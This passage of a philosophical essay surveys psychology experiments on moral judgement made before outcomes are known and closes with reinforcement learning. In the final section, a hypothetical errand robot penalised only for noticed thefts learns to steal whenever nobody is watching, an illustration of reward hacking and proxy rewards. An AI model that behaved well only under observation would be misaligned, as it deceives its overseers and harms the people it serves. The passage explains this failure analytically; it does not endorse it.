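Here n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and U(n) is how well things would go overall if they all did. U(0) is how well things would go if nobody used it. τ sets how much the difference matters to people, and β sets how readily they accept acts in general. For example, with τ = 2 and β = −1, the formula gives a 73% chance that someone will accept what John does if letting everyone choose makes no difference to how things go. If letting everyone choose would wreck the fishery, so that U(n) is one unit below U(0), the chance falls to 27%.

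The researchers tested whether participants had inferred that the town disapproved of the hook because 19 people held back from using it. They told 250 new participants that all the others would be interested in the hook but had a personal commitment to traditional fishing. When more than five users would destroy the fish, 51% accepted John's plan to use the hook, compared with 93% when no number of users could destroy them. The neighbours behaved identically in both stories, so their disapproval can't explain the difference.

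In another version, John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits but kill the fish if many people used it. His own profits would be safe whatever the others did, yet acceptance fell from 71% to 42% when the others were interested in using the oil. Participants therefore seem to have been thinking about everybody on the lake. This isn't quite Kant's test as some of his followers understand it, in which an act is wrong if it would defeat the actor's own purpose once everybody did it. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes universalisation, like bargaining, as a way of working out what everyone could agree to.

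Many people also do not universalise. In a further study, each participant judged John's act several times, with a different number of interested people each time. Of the participants, 55% always accepted it, 18% always rejected it, and only 27% changed their answer, mostly at the number where the harm would begin. The evidence from children is even weaker. The researchers asked 4- to 11-year-olds on Boston Common about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to allow it if no other child wanted a rock. But among those who judged both versions, about 79% gave the same answer twice, while 26 children switched in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite one.

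The minority who do universalise object to John's hook because of a collapse that isn't going to happen. John catches more fish, his neighbours catch as many as before and the lake survives, so an agent that learned from this outcome would learn to use the hook again. Universalising resembles Dewey's rehearsal in imagination, except that the person imagines everyone using the hook. It still takes some knowledge of the world, because someone who didn't know that overfished lakes run out of fish would have no reason to object.

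Asking what would happen if everybody did the same thing also requires choosing a principle to test. Letting everybody use the hook would empty the lake of fish, but letting everybody named John use it probably wouldn't. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose which principle to test, which is much the same problem as deciding what kind of act the robot's yoghurt plan is.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

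A new care worker may learn that certain acts are against the rules without hearing what they led to. Suppose her manager points out three violations: a tablet hidden in yoghurt, another in soup and another in tea. The rule might be narrow and forbid only hiding medicine in food or drink. Or it might be broad and forbid giving medicine with food or drink at all, even if the resident knows it is there. All three acts would break either rule.

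In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that people can settle such questions with the "size principle", which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. If a child hears someone call three Dalmatians "feps", she will probably guess that the word means Dalmatian. It could mean dog, but then it would be an odd coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

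The care worker can reason in the same way:

1. She lists the acts that each rule would forbid. Say the narrow rule covers 4 acts, and the broad rule covers 12, made up of those 4 and another 8 in which the resident knows about the medicine.
2. She works out how likely each example would be under each rule. If examples are random picks from whatever the rule forbids, any particular one has a chance of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the broad one.
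3. She multiplies these chances together for the three examples.
4. She multiplies each result by how plausible she found that rule to begin with, and compares the two.

| | Narrow rule (4 acts) | Broad rule (12 acts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of one particular example | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Chance of all three examples | 1/64 | 1/1,728 |
| Probability of the rule after one example, from an even start | 75% | 25% |
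| Probability of the rule after three examples, from an even start | 96% | 4% |

The three examples are 27 times more likely under the narrow rule, since 1,728 ÷ 64 = 27. Even if she first thought the broad rule nine times as plausible, she should now favour the narrow one by 27 to 9, which makes it 75% probable. She can then tell, without having observed an outcome of either act, that hiding a tablet in custard is forbidden and that stirring one in while the resident watches is not.

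The calculation depends on how the manager chose the examples. If he reported whatever violations happened that week, and the staff always hide tablets when they give them with food, he would have reported the same three acts under either rule, so the worker should learn nothing about which rule he has in mind. She also needs the idea of hiding something before she can consider a rule about it. A robot whose sensors register only tablets and yoghurt couldn't consider the narrow rule.

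Nichols and colleagues apply the size principle to the many moral rules that are "act-based", meaning that they forbid people to bring something about but not to let it happen. The rule against stealing, for example, doesn't require anyone to stop thieves. A rule against both causing and allowing something would cover more cases, so if every violation a child hears about was committed on purpose, the child has more reason to infer the act-based rule, just as with the narrow rule about tablets. This would explain the distinction without an innate moral grammar or a special role for emotion.

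In the experiments in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. The size principle alone seems too weak to explain this, because if the broader rule covers twice as many acts, one example favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have already learned that most rules are act-based, and so expect the next one to be. An innate expectation could produce the same quick inference, so this result alone doesn't show that the expectation is learned.

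The method finds the rule that somebody else is following, even if that rule is bad. Suppose the home let staff hide medicine from residents who complained a lot but not from anyone else. A worker could learn that bad rule from examples just as efficiently as a good one. She could then judge cases involving new residents and new foods in advance, but some of her judgments would be false.

### Aversion to acts that harm nobody

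People might also judge an act in advance by reacting to the act itself, without predicting any harm. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested for such a reaction in *Simulating Murder* (2012) by having people pretend to commit violent acts. Their 108 participants were in three groups. The first group used a hammer to hit a plastic pipe that stood in for a research assistant's shin, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun into the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else do all this. The third made similar movements with no pretend victim, such as cutting a cardboard loaf. The experimenter stressed that everything was pretend and that no harm would occur.

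The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels constrict and tends to increase in stressful, unpleasant states. They took some readings while participants were thinking about the action they were about to do or watch. Resistance rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform a pretend harm, 34 in people about to watch one and 29 in people about to do something harmless. Before participants had done or watched any action, the average increases were about 90, 31 and 30.

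Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the act itself, beyond any concern about its outcome. If participants had been reacting to the thought of a victim in pain, watching should have affected them as much as doing, because the imagined injury is the same. The questionnaires support this conclusion less clearly, since people who watched reported about as much negative feeling as people who acted. The researchers also excluded a third of the participants from the physiological analysis, mostly because of faulty equipment or unusable readings.

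People can be averse to an act without judging it wrong. The participants knew that hitting a plastic doll hurts nobody, and presumably few of them thought it was wrong. If their constricted blood vessels did count as a moral judgement, that judgement was false. Still, participants whose vascular resistance rose more were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, so aversion and judgement are somewhat connected. The correlation was modest (−0.32 among 71 participants) and doesn't show that one causes the other.

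Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that people condemn harmful acts partly because they would hate to perform them. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how much it would upset them to see someone in pain or to do something harmless but unpleasant, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. People's dislike of the harmless acts predicted how severely they condemned harm in moral dilemmas better than their distress at seeing pain did.

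Cushman and colleagues think that earlier outcomes may have taught people this aversion. The psychologist James Blair proposed that a child who repeatedly hits others and sees them cry eventually finds hitting itself unpleasant. This process would resemble model-free learning, in which an act acquires a value from the outcomes that followed it in the past.

It would also explain why people can fail to feel the aversion when it is needed. Signing a torture order feels like signing anything else, as Cushman and colleagues point out. Stirring a crushed tablet into yoghurt feels like stirring yoghurt, so a night worker might do it without the discomfort she'd feel if she had to hold the resident down.

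### Are some moral judgements innate?

The best-known evidence for an innate moral sense comes from a puppet experiment with babies. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a wooden "climber" that tried and failed to get up a hill. A "helper" then pushed it up, or a "hinderer" pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the capacity to evaluate others by how they treat people is "universal and unlearned". Goldman, in *Origins of morality puppet show style*, quotes their argument that the babies were judging as unaffected third parties, since neither puppet had done anything to them.

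Other researchers soon suggested a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies may just have liked whichever puppet they associated with the bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested the effect of bouncing against that of the climber's gaze, and concluded that babies prefer helpers when the gaze shows where the climber is trying to go.

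The larger problem is that the result has been hard to repeat. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone had detailed advice from Hamlin for their study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories for *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They had usable data from 567 babies, and about 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper, which is what guessing would produce.

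However, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that 11-month-olds looked more at a helper in a scenario with a ball instead of a hill. It suggests that the ball scenario may produce a larger effect and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. Babies may therefore have a weak preference for helpers, or may develop one later than the 2007 study suggested, but the hill experiment no longer provides much evidence that the preference is innate.

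Even a successful replication would provide little evidence about how people judge acts before seeing their outcomes. The babies saw the climber get to the top or end up at the bottom before they chose, so they were reacting to an outcome. A six-month-old has also had six months of experience with other people helping her or failing to.

### Which senses of "before" do these experiments support?

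People judge acts before those particular acts have outcomes. Participants in *Simulating Murder* reacted before they moved, and John's critics objected before he caught a fish.

The nonsense-word, universalisation and rule-learning studies also support the view that people can morally judge a kind of act before they have personally seen any of its outcomes. The studies differ in how much people need to know about outcomes. The children in Smetana's study needed someone to tell them that the act made others cry. John's critics needed to know how fisheries collapse, but they didn't need to know of anyone who had used the hook. Someone who learns a rule from labelled examples needn't hear about outcomes, although the people who supply the labels may have learned from outcomes themselves. The pretend violence is harder to place, because few participants are likely to have cut anyone's throat,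 but most have probably hurt somebody and seen the reaction.

None of these studies shows moral judgement before any experience of outcomes. The closest claim came from the infant experiment, whose main result has not held up. This doesn't refute Ross or Peacocke, who were talking about what justifies a moral principle, but the sceptic can't cite these studies as examples of people making moral judgements without experience of outcomes.

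## How much of human moral foresight is itself learned from outcomes?

The people who judged nonsense acts, fishing hooks and rubber knives in advance all had years of experience. If that experience produced their verdicts, human moral foresight is more like reinforcement learning than sceptics allow. Some psychologists think experience does produce such verdicts, and a few have begun to test this by controlling which outcomes people see.

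### Two ways of learning from results

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed that moral judgement draws on two kinds of learning that computer scientists had already described. Both wanted to explain a well-known puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch and divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, she can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Each act costs one life and saves five. Most people accept flipping the switch, but about 90% condemn the push, according to Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*

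In model-free learning, the learner stores a value for each act in each kind of situation, but nothing about why the act earned that value. After each result, the stored value moves part of the way towards what happened:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the value. Suppose a toddler starts with a value of 0 for pushing other children, every push ends in tears that count as −10 for her, and α is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after one push, −3.6 after two and about −8.9 after ten. By then she dislikes the idea of pushing again, even if she doesn't picture the tears.

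In model-based learning, the learner finds out what leads to what and values an act by predicting its results. This takes more effort, but she can change that value as soon as she learns that the act's results will differ.

Experiments on rats show the difference between the two kinds of learning. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then take it out of the box, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back. Under some conditions it keeps pressing the lever. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) quotes Cushman's explanation that the rat has attached a positive value to pressing the lever in that box, with nothing connecting the lever to food. Losing its appetite therefore makes no difference. Under other conditions rats stop pressing, as they would if they expected food from the lever and didn't want any, so they seem to be capable of both kinds of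 learning.

Pushing somebody usually turns out badly, on playgrounds and in films, so people store a low value for it, while flipping a switch has no such history. In the footbridge case, model-free learning makes people recoil from the push, even though they can use model-based learning to predict that it will save five people. The volunteers who disliked firing a replica gun at a researcher were in a similar position to the rat, because the value they had attached to the act still affected them when they knew the usual result would not follow.

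Few of those volunteers can have shot anybody, but Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, suggests several other sources for the bad value. Like James Blair, she thinks that young children learn from the cries that follow when they hit someone, and she adds that they learn from punishments and parents' warnings. People may also learn by watching others, though Ayars warns that the evidence for model-free learning by observation is still tentative. Or someone might use her model of the world to imagine an act's results, then store a value for the act as though she had done it. If so, a care worker who pictures a resident finding grit in her yoghurt could come to dislike hiding tablets in food without ever doing it.

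Crockett also thinks that part of the reaction isn't learned. People and animals reflexively hold back when they expect something unpleasant, and she suggests that this reflex can cut short a train of thought. This might explain why people think it worse to drop a man through a trapdoor to stop the trolley than to divert the trolley onto a track where he happens to be standing. Suppose that saving five people counts as +5 and the man's death as −1, so that either act totals 4, but that thinking about the death makes a person halve the weight of it and of everything that depends on it. If the trolley is diverted, only the death loses weight, and the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the five survive because the man's body stops the trolley, so both numbers are halved and the total is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

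### Disliking an act and thinking it wrong

Ayars doubts that model-free learning can explain moral judgement by itself, because people learn to dislike many things that they don't think are wrong. In one of her examples, Sam has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. Sam expected a pleasant half hour, so his prediction error is enormous, and he may hate cafés from then on. But it would be odd if he started to find other people's visits to cafés morally suspect.

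To disapprove of an act, a person needs more than a dislike of it. Ayars suggests that they may also have to recognise that the act breaks a moral rule. No rule forbids smacking a plastic doll against a table, so people can hate doing it and still think it permissible. In the footbridge case, people would recognise a rule against deliberately harming someone, and their learned dislike of pushing might make the violation feel more serious. This is plausible, but it removes much of the appeal of Cushman's proposal, which was that it could explain such judgements without assuming that people know complicated rules.

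Ayars's other main objection is that people with different histories don't seem to judge differently. Boys use physical force more than girls and watch more violence, so they have had more opportunity to learn that it ends badly. Yet in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person in cases like the footbridge. Poorer people are exposed to more violence, but people of different cultures, religions and levels of education give much the same answers. Children condemn the push by age three. People object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, although hardly anyone can have learned the results of doing that from experience.

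These comparisons are indirect. A boy who pushes another child and gets the toy may learn that pushing works, so children who push more often haven't necessarily had worse experiences of it. Ayars also considers the reply that a very small amount of bad experience might be enough, and that almost every three-year-old would have had that much. That could be true, but without a way to measure how much is enough, it mostly makes the theory harder to test. A better test would be to give people different outcomes at random and see whether their judgements change.

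### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran this kind of test in four experiments with 2,328 people, reported in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas in which following a moral rule led to one choice and simply comparing costs and benefits led to the other. After each choice, participants read about its consequences before moving on to a different dilemma.

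One dilemma takes place on a sinking ferry in 1987. A man has frozen on a rope ladder and is blocking the passengers behind him. If you push him off, he will probably die, but the others can escape. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two worlds. In the first, cost–benefit reasoning always worked. If the participant pushed the man, everyone behind him was saved, and if not, they all drowned. In the second, following the rule against harming others always worked. If the participant left the man alone, he soon fell off and the rest escaped, but if pushed, he caught the ladder with his foot and brought it down, and everyone drowned.

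Following the rule meant acting in some dilemmas and doing nothing in others. In one dilemma that required action, a vet who experiments on animals to develop vaccines must decide whether to resign, and following the rule means resigning. Participants therefore couldn't do well just by learning to always say yes or always say no.

In the first experiment, the share of people making the cost–benefit choice rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last when such choices worked. When rules worked, it fell from 56% to 44%. The researchers then looked for effects outside the dilemmas:

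| Experiment | People | Later test | Difference between the two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 387 | Questionnaire on harming a few people to help more | People for whom cost–benefit reasoning had worked were more accepting of such harm |
| 2 | 380 | The same questionnaire, another on moral rules, and a £200 donation to divide | Attitudes differed again. The cost–benefit group gave £97.70 to the charity that broke a moral rule, and the other group gave £86.73 |
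| 3 | 834 | The same questionnaires and three donations | Attitudes differed, but the researchers could not detect a difference in donations across the whole sample |
| 4 | 727 | A seemingly unrelated study about two hours later | Attitudes and donations differed among people who seemed to have learned about ways of deciding |

The charity in the second experiment campaigns for trials that infect healthy volunteers with a virus to develop vaccines faster. The alternative was a charity for conventional medical research. Participants knew the researchers would carry out one person's decision with real money.

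The fourth experiment matters because participants in the first three may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and acted accordingly. In the fourth, participants thought different people were running the second study. Two hours is too short a time to show that the change lasted, though.

Maier and colleagues think that many participants learned how far to trust a way of deciding, which they call metacognitive learning, rather than learning about particular acts. A person who regrets pushing the man might conclude that she shouldn't push people, or that she shouldn't trust her own calculations when they conflict with a rule. Only the second lesson would affect what she thinks about vaccine trials. Computer models of metacognitive learning best fit 86% to 93% of participants when cost–benefit reasoning worked, but only 28% to 42% when rules worked. The researchers suggest that this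 is because there is one method of weighing costs and benefits but many moral rules. For example, someone who learns from the ferry that killing is a bad idea has learned nothing about fraud.

The results fit Mill's view that moral rules preserve lessons from past experience. They also suggest that people might come to insist on rules regardless of the consequences because following rules had good consequences for them. Maier and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of people would keep following moral rules even after doing so had mostly turned out badly. That seems too much to infer from 13 stories in which one way of deciding never failed, especially since people who abandon a rule in a story may still follow it in real life.

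Outcomes also changed people's choices more reliably than their moral judgments. Before each choice, participants rated how morally right the act was. These ratings changed less than the choices did. The second experiment found no detectable change in the ratings, but an analysis of all four experiments together did find an effect. Some participants may have been rating the act itself, regardless of its outcome.

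Participants in these experiments already knew that drowning is bad. After each story, they rated the outcome from −100 to 100, and the researchers treated those ratings as what people learned from. Participants therefore arrived with the equivalent of a reward function, and learned which way of deciding led to outcomes they rated higher. The experiments show that outcomes can change which strategy people trust, but not that outcomes taught them to care about the passengers.

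### Do people remember the results or just the feeling?

The 13 dilemmas couldn't clearly show whether participants were predicting results or repeating whatever had gone well. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues therefore had 130 people make the same choice 125 times.

Each participant played a railway employee who must send a runaway wagon, full of explosives and dangerous germs, down one of two tracks. One track leads to a reservoir, where the wagon may explode and infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of those who catch it. The other is officially closed, and a colleague working there will probably die unless he sees the wagon in time. Sending the wagon to the reservoir follows the closure sign and the rule against killing, but it puts about two lives at risk instead of one.

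The computer that controls the points sends the wagon the wrong way 30% of the time. Suppose a participant chooses the colleague's track, the computer sends the wagon to the reservoir instead, and nothing explodes. A model-free learner learns that choosing the colleague's track went well and chooses it again. A model-based learner learns that the reservoir was safe and chooses the reservoir next time.

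| Where the wagon went | Result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner | Choices that participants repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the participant sent it | Good | Repeats | Repeats | 90.2% |
| Where the participant sent it | Bad | Switches | Switches | 87.0% |
| The wrong way | Good | Repeats | Switches | 88.6% |
| The wrong way | Bad | Switches | Repeats | 88.7% |

When the wagon went the right way, both kinds of learner would do the same thing, and participants repeated their choice more often after a good result. When it went the wrong way, the two kinds of learning have opposite effects, and in the averages they seem to have cancelled out. The researchers modelled each choice as a mixture:

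value of a choice = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The average w was 0.45, so participants relied on the two kinds of learning about equally, slightly favoring model-free. But the effects were small. Participants repeated nearly nine in ten choices regardless of the outcome, which suggests that most had settled views about the dilemma or wanted to finish the 125 wagons quickly. They may also have been learning about the two tracks rather than about rules and calculation.

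Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, used a similar task with real electric shocks. Their 36 participants chose between pictures that led, by common or rare routes, to other pictures that might carry a shock. The shocks were for the participant in some rounds and for a stranger in others. At the end, the researchers delivered a tenth of the accumulated shocks. The average w was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. Participants were quicker to abandon a choice after it led to a shock for the stranger, even if it had done so by a rare route.

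People may therefore learn to avoid hurting others somewhat more automatically than they learn to avoid being hurt themselves. This could be useful, since someone who recoils from harmful acts doesn't have to work out each time whether to do one. But they could also learn to avoid an act that did harm only by bad luck. Lockwood and colleagues assumed their participants already knew that hurting strangers is wrong. They say that adults learned this as children but still have to learn which acts hurt others.

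People can also learn from being told that they were wrong, without seeing any harm. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports that participants learned arbitrary new moral rules within 30 attempts from feedback on whether their choices were morally correct, and kept applying the rules after the feedback stopped. This feedback is more like the nurse's rating of the yoghurt plan than the resident's hours of sleep.

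None of these experiments explains why people care about harm in the first place. On Crockett's account, a child comes to dislike pushing partly because it makes other children cry, but she can learn this way only if she already finds their crying unpleasant.

### When results distort the verdict

In Maier and colleagues' study, 61% of participants said the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had made the right decision. But the researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance, and nobody on the ladder could have known whether the man's foot would catch.

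Jonathan Baron and John Hershey named this tendency in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. People rated the decision as better when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Outcomes affected ratings even among participants who said, when asked, that outcomes shouldn't matter.

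Outcome bias makes it harder for people to learn from experience which acts are right given what they know when they act. A surgeon who makes a reasonable decision and loses the patient may learn not to make that decision again.

Still, blaming people for results might be a sensible way to teach them, and Cushman has suggested that this is partly why people do it. Suppose a care worker who leaves the medicine trolley unlocked has a 5% chance each night that a resident takes something harmful, and one who locks it has a 0.1% chance. If managers punish only when a resident comes to harm, they will punish the careless worker 50 times as often. They don't need to find out who was careless, which is hard to observe, and even a well-meaning worker will eventually learn to lock the trolley.

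This defends outcome-based punishment as training, not as an accurate verdict on any particular night, since careful workers will sometimes be blamed and careless ones usually won't. The method also depends on somebody noticing the harm. If a resident never finds out that she was deceived, the deceiver isn't punished and nobody learns from the deception.

### Can people trust what they have learned?

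The philosopher Peter Railton is fairly optimistic about moral intuitions that come from experience. In a 2014 paper that Greene summarises, he describes a defence lawyer who has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury, though she can't say exactly why. She drops her detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Railton thinks the feeling that guided her drew on years of learning about people. It was neither a reflex nor explicit reasoning.

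Railton makes a similar point about a case in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, use several kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. People condemn them but struggle to explain why, which some psychologists have taken as a sign that the reaction has no good reason behind it. Railton replies that the pair took a reckless gamble with their relationship, that people may sense this even when they can't put it into words, and that these psychologists have let the lucky outcome mislead them.

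Railton (2017) argues in *Moral Learning* that people learn morality much as they learn about space and causes, by building models of the world and correcting them when their expectations fail. He points out that when a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain activity can trace short cuts it has never taken. Children similarly learn to judge people from a point of view other than their own. As they get older, for instance, they become more willing to believe a reliable stranger over an unreliable person they know. He thinks such learning can produce concern for harm to others without an innate moral faculty, and can lead someone to reject the norms she grew up with.

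Railton relies partly on the puppet experiments with babies, whose best-known result has not held up in later studies. His evidence about older children's trust doesn't depend on those experiments, but it concerns whether children know whom to believe, not whether they know what is wrong.

Greene agrees that learned intuitions can be intelligent. He thinks they need good data and a good trainer to be reliable. Good data are cases that represent the situations in which the person will use what she has learned. Somebody who learns to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean, but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba. A good trainer provides feedback that matches what really matters. The trainer can be a person or anything else that signals which fish are worth catching.

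Greene illustrates bad training with a rat whose favourite food contains a poison it can't taste. The poison builds up slowly and eventually kills the rat, but every meal is enjoyable and so teaches it to eat more. Neither faster learning nor better predictions of how the next meal will taste would help. Greene does see an advantage for a model-based rat if it could understand English, because someone could tell it about the poison and it could add that fact to its model. A model-free rat would have to feel ill before it changed.

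The care-home robot that sedates a resident and records a good night's sleep has the rat's problem. A human care worker has it too if residents' complaints are her only feedback. Residents complain only about the hidden tablets they find, so she could easily learn to hide tablets better. Unlike the model-free rat, she can also listen to someone who explains why hiding them is wrong.

People can learn different things even from accurate feedback. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), which describes a talk by Lieder, says that people who attend to how their past acts affected distant strangers give strangers more consideration later, while people who attend mainly to their own group become more tribal. This supports Greene's worry that in disputes between groups, experience may train each side to favour itself.

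The two men disagree less than they first appear to. Railton accepts that learned responses can be only as good as the experience and concepts behind them. Greene accepts that intuition often works well in everyday dealings among people who know each other, but he thinks people give their moral intuitions "way too much credit" on questions they disagree about. Railton's lawyer had years of jury verdicts to show her whether she had read jurors correctly, but few people get feedback that good on whether they have treated somebody wrongly.

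Greene argues that even an inborn sense of right and wrong would come from trial and error, over a longer period. An animal born with a fear of its predators benefits from what happened to earlier animals, including those that were eaten. People also keep some cultural practices and drop others after seeing how they turn out. If a baby dislikes the sound of crying from birth, she hasn't learned this from her own experience, but what happened to her ancestors may explain it.

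This is a claim about where moral dispositions come from, so it doesn't refute Peacocke's view that some moral principles need no justification from experience. People's ability to count presumably evolved too, but that doesn't make arithmetic a theory about evolutionary history. A long history of trial and error also doesn't guarantee good training. Natural selection preserves traits that help creatures leave descendants, and Greene worries that these could include a tendency to favour one's own group at others' expense.

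## What can an agent trained on rewards predict about an act it has not tried?

People seem to learn part of their moral foresight from outcomes, and an agent with only outcome feedback has to learn all of it that way. The agent's ability to predict anything useful about an act it has never tried depends on how it stores what it has learned. What its designers reward determines whether the prediction has anything to do with wrongness.

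### How a value estimate changes

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to learn from reward. The agent keeps a value estimate, Q(s,a), for every act a in every state s. To choose, it looks up the numbers for the acts available and usually picks the highest, so the estimate has to exist before the outcome does. After acting, it corrects the number:

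Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

- s is the state the agent was in, and a is the act it chose.
- r is the reward it then received, and s′ is the state it ended up in.
- max Q(s′,a′) is the highest current estimate among the acts a′ available in s′.
- γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of each correction.

The agent adds the reward it has just received to its forecast of later rewards, and moves its old estimate of the act's value towards that sum. It can do this before everything that follows from the act has happened.

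Suppose a robot runs errands for one tenant in a shared house. She wants milk, and the only milk in the fridge belongs to a housemate. Bringing her the milk earns a reward of 1. The housemate then complains, and the robot's only available action is to apologise, which earns −4 and ends the episode. Every estimate starts at 0, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

1. The robot takes the milk. Its estimate for apologising is still 0, so its estimate for taking the milk becomes 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.5.
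2. It apologises, and that estimate becomes 0 + 0.5 × [−4 − 0] = −2.
3. Another day it takes the milk again. The estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 0.5] = −0.15.

After one theft, the robot's estimate of the value of stealing milk is positive, because the complaint has not yet affected it. After two, the estimate is slightly negative. If the robot kept stealing, the estimate would settle at 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.6, but the robot would probably stop well before that, since leaving the milk alone is worth 0.

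### An umbrella in the hall

Now it is raining, the tenant wants an umbrella, and a visitor has left one in the hall. The robot has never taken an umbrella.

If the robot keeps a separate entry for each act, the entry for taking the umbrella is still 0. The designer chose that starting number, and nothing the robot learned about milk has changed it, so it isn't a forecast that the theft would do no harm. A designer could start every entry at −10 instead, but then the robot would avoid everything it hadn't tried, including holding the door open. The sceptic is right about this kind of agent, because it learns nothing about an act until it has done it.

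Agents with realistic tasks can't work this way, because they almost never meet exactly the same state twice. They calculate estimates from features that many acts share. Suppose the robot uses two features, each of which is 1 if it applies to the act and 0 if it doesn't:

estimate = w₁ × (brings the tenant what she wants) + w₂ × (takes something without consent)

Learning now changes the weights, w₁ and w₂. After each act, every weight moves by α × error × feature. Suppose ordinary errands have brought w₁ to 1, while w₂ is still 0. The robot takes the housemate's milk and expects 1, but the total is −2.6, an error of −3.6. Both weights fall by 1.8, because one bad result isn't enough to tell whether the fetching or the taking was to blame. Later errands with the tenant's own milk go well and raise w₁ again, while further thefts go badly. The weights that fit both kinds of errand are w₁ =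 1 and w₂ = −3.6. The robot then rates taking the umbrella at 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, though it has never taken one.

This is a forecast about an untried act, but the robot needed the right feature and the right contrasting examples to make it. If everything it had stolen was food, a weight on "takes other people's food" would fit its experience equally well, and taking the umbrella would score 1. A neural network learns its features, so "takes something without consent" may not be among them.

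In a third version, the housemates complain only about thefts they notice, and the robot loses reward only when they complain. A robot that can tell whether anyone is watching would learn to put its large negative weight on being noticed.

| How the robot learned | Estimate for the umbrella, visitor watching | Estimate for the umbrella, hall empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate entry for each act | 0 | 0 |
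| Shared features, with a penalty for every theft | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Shared features, with a penalty only for noticed thefts | −2.6 | 1 |

The robot in the last row correctly predicts that taking the umbrella from an empty hall will earn 1. If it can't tell whether anybody will notice, and the chance that somebody will is p, it estimates a reward of 1 − 3.6p, so it will take the umbrella whenever p is below about 28%. Someone who watched it only when the hall was busy would think it never stole.

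Predicting the reward for an act is therefore different from knowing that the act is wrong. A simple test is to keep the theft the same and change only the chance of detection. Taking the visitor's umbrella is about as wrong in an empty hall as in a busy one, so if the robot's estimate rises from −2.6 in the busy hall to 1 in the empty one, it does not measure how wrong the theft is.

Researchers call the reward in this third version a proxy, because it stands in for what the designers care about. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as doing well by the proxy reward and badly by the true one. It also gives Skalse and colleagues' test, under which a proxy is "hackable" if it and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. "Steal only from an empty hall" and "never steal" are such a pair. Over ten rainy days with nobody about, the proxy gives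 the first policy 10 and the second 0, while a reward that penalised every theft would give them −26 and 0.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would call this goal misspecification, meaning that the designers trained the system on the wrong objective. It contrasts this with goal misgeneralisation, in which the objective is right but the agent learns the wrong goal. Its example is a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level. The robot that has stolen only food could fail in the same way even if it lost reward for every theft. Better generalisation would fix that robot but not the one whose housemates don't notice, which already generalises correctly from a reward that leaves out most of what is wrong with the act.

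### What the average leaves out

One lucky theft doesn't have to mislead a reward learner. With α at 1, the robot's estimate for an act would depend entirely on what happened last time, which is an extreme form of outcome bias. With a small α, the estimate moves towards the average over many attempts. If people notice a quarter of thefts, that average is 1 − 3.6 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the robot's estimate will stay near 0.1 whether or not the latest theft is noticed.

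An estimate of this kind is much closer to prospective rightness than to objective rightness, because it weights each possible outcome by its probability. An agent that had treated enough patients like John would prescribe Jill's drug B.

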